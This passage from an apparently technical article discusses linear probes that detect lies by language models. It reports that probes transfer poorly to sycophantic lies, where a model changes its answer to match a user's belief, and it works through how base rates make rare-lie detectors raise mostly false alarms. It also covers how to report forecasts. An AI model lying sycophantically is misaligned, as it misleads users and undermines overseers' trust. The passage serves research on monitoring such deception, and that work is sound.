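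Sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief, are especially hard to catch. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on facts, logic, definitions, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's data but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect sycophantic lies. Further training may make probes trained on other kinds of truth less effective on these lies, since such probes scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

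Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma w_B}}$$

Σ is the covariance of the new data, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. If the second probe is nearly perfect, agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. The measure helps explain why transfer fails, but forecasting with it requires labeled examples of the new kind of lie, and anyone who has those can test the first probe directly.

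Using several specialized probes may be more realistic than looking for one that detects every lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single general probe and by 0.108 with probes matched to types of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit on what someone choosing in advance could expect.

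### Rare behaviors and false alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, or no alarms at all. On Llama-3.3-70B, one of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on a set containing 139 lies. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the lies.

Even a probe that catches most cases can produce mostly false alarms if the behavior is rare. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its answers, and a probe flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are lies and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest answers. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct:

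$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx 0.15$$

If half the answers in a test set were lies, 95% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Reporting only that figure would badly mislead anyone who plans to use the probe on ordinary traffic.

If 1% of answers are lies, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would make 48% of the alarms correct, provided the probe still caught 90% of lies. But a stricter threshold usually misses more lies. The best detector that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught 47% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. With the same share of lies, about a third of its alarms would be correct. That may be good enough if each alarm only triggers a slower, more reliable check.

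### What a forecast should report

Researchers should report a forecast's expected error on held-out cases alongside the error of the best simple baseline. For a rare behavior, they should report the share of cases caught and the share of alarms that are correct, at a stated threshold and base rate. These estimates need uncertainty intervals that account for the choice of models as well as the number of prompts. Researchers should also describe the models, prompts and training methods tested, and name in advance a result that would count against the forecast.

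Suppose the first model fails on 100 of next month's 1,000 prompts, and the engineer's regression forecasts that the second model will repeat 40% of these failures. If the true rate is exactly 40%, the count will still vary by chance, falling between about 30 and 50 in 95% of such samples. Errors in the regression widen the range, perhaps to between 25 and 55. The engineer can write: "The second model will repeat 25 to 55 of the first model's failures. This forecast applies to chat models tested without further fine-tuning, on prompts from our current customers. A count outside the range would be evidence against it. If, over the next ten models, the regression with CKA is no more accurate than the one using only accuracy and size, we will stop using CKA for these forecasts."
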